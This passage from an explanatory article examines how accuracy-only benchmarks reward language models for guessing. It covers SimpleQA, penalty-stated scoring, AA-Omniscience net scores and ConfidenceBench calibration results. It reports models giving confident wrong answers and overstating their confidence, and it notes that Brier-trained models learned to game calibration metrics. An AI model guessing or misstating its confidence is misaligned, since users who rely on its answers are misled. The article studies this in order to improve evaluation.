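In the training experiments, researchers could compare models that differed only in their reward. Outsiders can't do this with commercial models, because they see the answers and any stated confidence but usually not the reward used in training. They can still measure how often a released model guesses, how often it declines to answer, and how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy.

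### Accuracy scores and guessing

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The table shows how two OpenAI models did on it.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy, even though it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were instructed to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So o4-mini's original lead came from guessing more often.

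These figures come from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026). Kalai and colleagues argue there that hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements, persist partly because most tests reward guessing over saying "I don't know", as correctness-only training does.

Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks from four leaderboards, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine give essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could score a 3 or 4, and a fair answer containing factual errors could score a 5 or 6.

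This shows what the tests reward, but not how much they have changed the models. They would have changed the models only if developers chose data and algorithms that raise these scores. Developers plausibly did, since Google and OpenAI have both published results on several of the ten benchmarks. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* claims, more modestly, that evaluations mostly encourage guessing rather than directly causing hallucinations. The pressure to score well can't be overwhelming, because OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it often declines to answer, which lowers its accuracy on tests like SimpleQA.

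### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how many points it will lose for a wrong answer on a test. The penalties are the same as in the abstention quiz that some of the training rewards are based on. With a penalty of 3, for example, answering is worthwhile only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right.

In February 2026 they tried this on four models with a simple way of reducing errors. Each model answered a question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. The table shows scores without and with this check. The last two columns give the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

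| Model | Accuracy, no scoring stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who wanted to top an accuracy leaderboard would leave it out. When errors were penalized, the check improved every score whether or not the question stated the penalty, so penalizing errors is enough to make the check worthwhile. Stating the penalty also lets a model adapt to it, and all four models scored higher when it was stated, even without the check.

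Stating the penalty in the question can also change how models rank. Without the check, Claude Opus 4.5 scored higher than GPT-5 (0.07 to 0.05) when the penalty was hidden, but lower (0.14 to 0.18) when the question stated it.

The models declined more often as the stated penalty rose, but not often enough. Without the check, all four had negative scores at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

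Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a model could do well on this test and still guess in ordinary use. They argue for stating the penalty because a model otherwise can't tell whether an error is trivial or dangerous. They accept that tests with unstated penalties could measure whether a model judges this itself, if testers could agree on how harmful each error is. They also note that sorting responses into right, wrong and declined leaves no place for hedged answers such as "I would guess…".

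Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense propose instead that leaderboards report a calibration score next to accuracy, and they consider the two reforms compatible. Kalai and colleagues warn that calibration error is a poor measure of hallucination, because a model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero. Models trained on the Brier score alone learned to do this.

### A benchmark that subtracts for errors

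*AA-Omniscience* (2025), by Jackson, Keating and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, introduced a test of 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, and declining scores zero. The prompt tells the model to decline unless it is confident, but doesn't give the exact penalty. Only three of the first 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have come fourth.

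The test also measures a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among questions the model didn't get right. GPT-5 had one of the two highest accuracies at launch, 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about 49% of all questions wrong and had a net score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score, 4.8, although its accuracy was 36%.

Scores have since risen sharply. On the revised question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which means it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which was unreleased in mid-November, had the lowest hallucination rate among models that got at least 45% right.

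The size of the penalty determines which of these two models ranks first. If Gemini 4 Carbon got 45% right, the lowest figure consistent with that report, it got about 2.3% wrong.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if 45% right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 79 | 45 |
| 1 | 67 | 43 |
| 3 | 43 | 38 |
| 9 | −29 | 24 |

With these figures, the order changes at a penalty of about 3.5. If Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy were higher, it would change at a lower penalty. The calculation assumes that the answers stay the same whatever the penalty, but Fable 5.2 might decline to answer more often if the question stated a penalty of 9.

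A penalty of 1 for each wrong answer has been enough to change which released model ranks first. On the earlier question set, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, at 67%, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the higher net score, 44 to 43.

Artificial Analysis (2026) weighs accuracy against hallucination differently in its October 2026 Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several benchmarks. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience gets 10% of the weight and "non-hallucination" gets 5%. If non-hallucination means one minus the hallucination rate, this combination can penalize a correct answer. Suppose a model gets 79 of 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and declines 9. Its hallucination rate is 12/21, or 57%, so it earns 7.90 + 2.14 = 10.04 points. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, the rate rises to 12/20, or 60%, and it earns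 8.00 + 2.00 = 10.00 points. The loss is tiny, but it means that the combination violates the best-effort condition, which the net score satisfies.

### Stated confidence in 2026 models

A model's choice to answer or decline shows only whether its confidence is above some cut-off. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a probability from 0 to 100 with each answer. The test has 200 private multiple-choice questions, and each model took it three times. A quarter of the questions are "unknowable", such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. The rest cover mathematics, spatial reasoning and exact words from well-known books. One human volunteer also took the test, with internet access and a minute per question.

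The last column of the table gives the Brier score each model would get if it always stated its overall accuracy as its confidence, as the invented model Steady does.

| | Accuracy (%) | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0 | 0.07 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7 | 0.09 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5 | 0.05 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
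| GPT-5 | 76.6 | 0.07 | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0 | 0.10 | 0.145 | 0.214 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4 | 0.20 | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3 | 0.34 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro have the same Brier score for different reasons. Gemini got more questions right, while Opus's stated confidence was more informative. Opus's Brier score was 0.079 better than it would have been with the same confidence on every answer, compared with 0.040 for Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated confidence was no better than a constant, and Flash-Lite's was much worse.

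Newer models mostly did better. The Brier score fell from 0.191 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.149 for Opus 4.5 and 0.103 for Opus 4.6. Flash-Lite is the exception, since it is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro but scored worse. With only 200 questions, small differences such as that between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 mean little. The mix of questions also makes it unusually easy to tell doubtful answers from safe ones, because it takes little self-knowledge to recognise that some questions, such as one about the colour of a kiosk, are unanswerable.

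Results on more ordinary work are less encouraging. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave models folders of invented financial documents and asked 41 questions three times each. In the easier version, where the folder held only the documents needed for the answer, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 answers. Its average confidence was 98.5%, but only 82.9% of its answers were correct.

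Sánchez also tested models on reading charts, where GPT-5.6-sol's average confidence was 97.9% and its accuracy 97.1%. Its confidence was almost the same on the document questions, but its accuracy was 14 points lower, so the chart results alone would overstate its calibration. Some of the difference in accuracy may come from the marking, since two of the 41 document questions were defective and an audit found that the automatic grader affected several conclusions.

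Some released models are underconfident, and others are overconfident. On the charts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had an average confidence of 89.3% but was right 97.1% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had an average confidence of 97.8% but was right 84.3% of the time.

### What laboratories have disclosed

OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report contains the best-known calibration result from a laboratory, though it is now mainly of historical interest. The model was well calibrated before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and less so afterwards. This result concerned the probabilities the model computed for multiple-choice answers, not the confidence it stated. The later tests show that a model can still state informative confidence after post-training. They measured only finished models, so they can't show whether post-training still makes calibration worse.

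Laboratories seldom publish calibration results for their models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in reports on nine models or model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they describe this as an illustration and not a complete survey. Readers also can't tell from a missing result whether the laboratory used a scoring rule in training.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested how well models could fill gaps in proofs. The best-calibrated models were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, each with an expected calibration error of 0.12, and Claude Opus 4.5, with 0.13. The paper concludes from these results that the three models "almost certainly" had an additional training signal linking confidence to correctness, such as a calibration loss.

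A model's calibration can change with its reasoning effort or its prompt, without any change in training. ConfidenceBench ran the same GPT-5 model at three levels of reasoning effort, and its Brier score was 0.141 at low effort and 0.117 at the standard setting. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested how well models judge whether a text is faithful to its source, and found that new prompts reduced calibration error in every model from three companies.

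Wu, Liu and colleagues, some of whom work at ByteDance's Seed laboratory, published the clearest example of a commercial laboratory using scoring rules. They trained a research model with four billion parameters, and their paper doesn't establish that ByteDance trains its products this way. Kalai's work at OpenAI proposes a change to tests and doesn't disclose how OpenAI rewards its models.

Without knowing what reward Claude Opus 4.6 was trained on, no one can attribute its low Brier score to a scoring rule. GPT-5.6-sol's almost constant stated confidence of 98% doesn't rule out that OpenAI used one, since models trained with proper scoring rules also stayed overconfident on unfamiliar questions.
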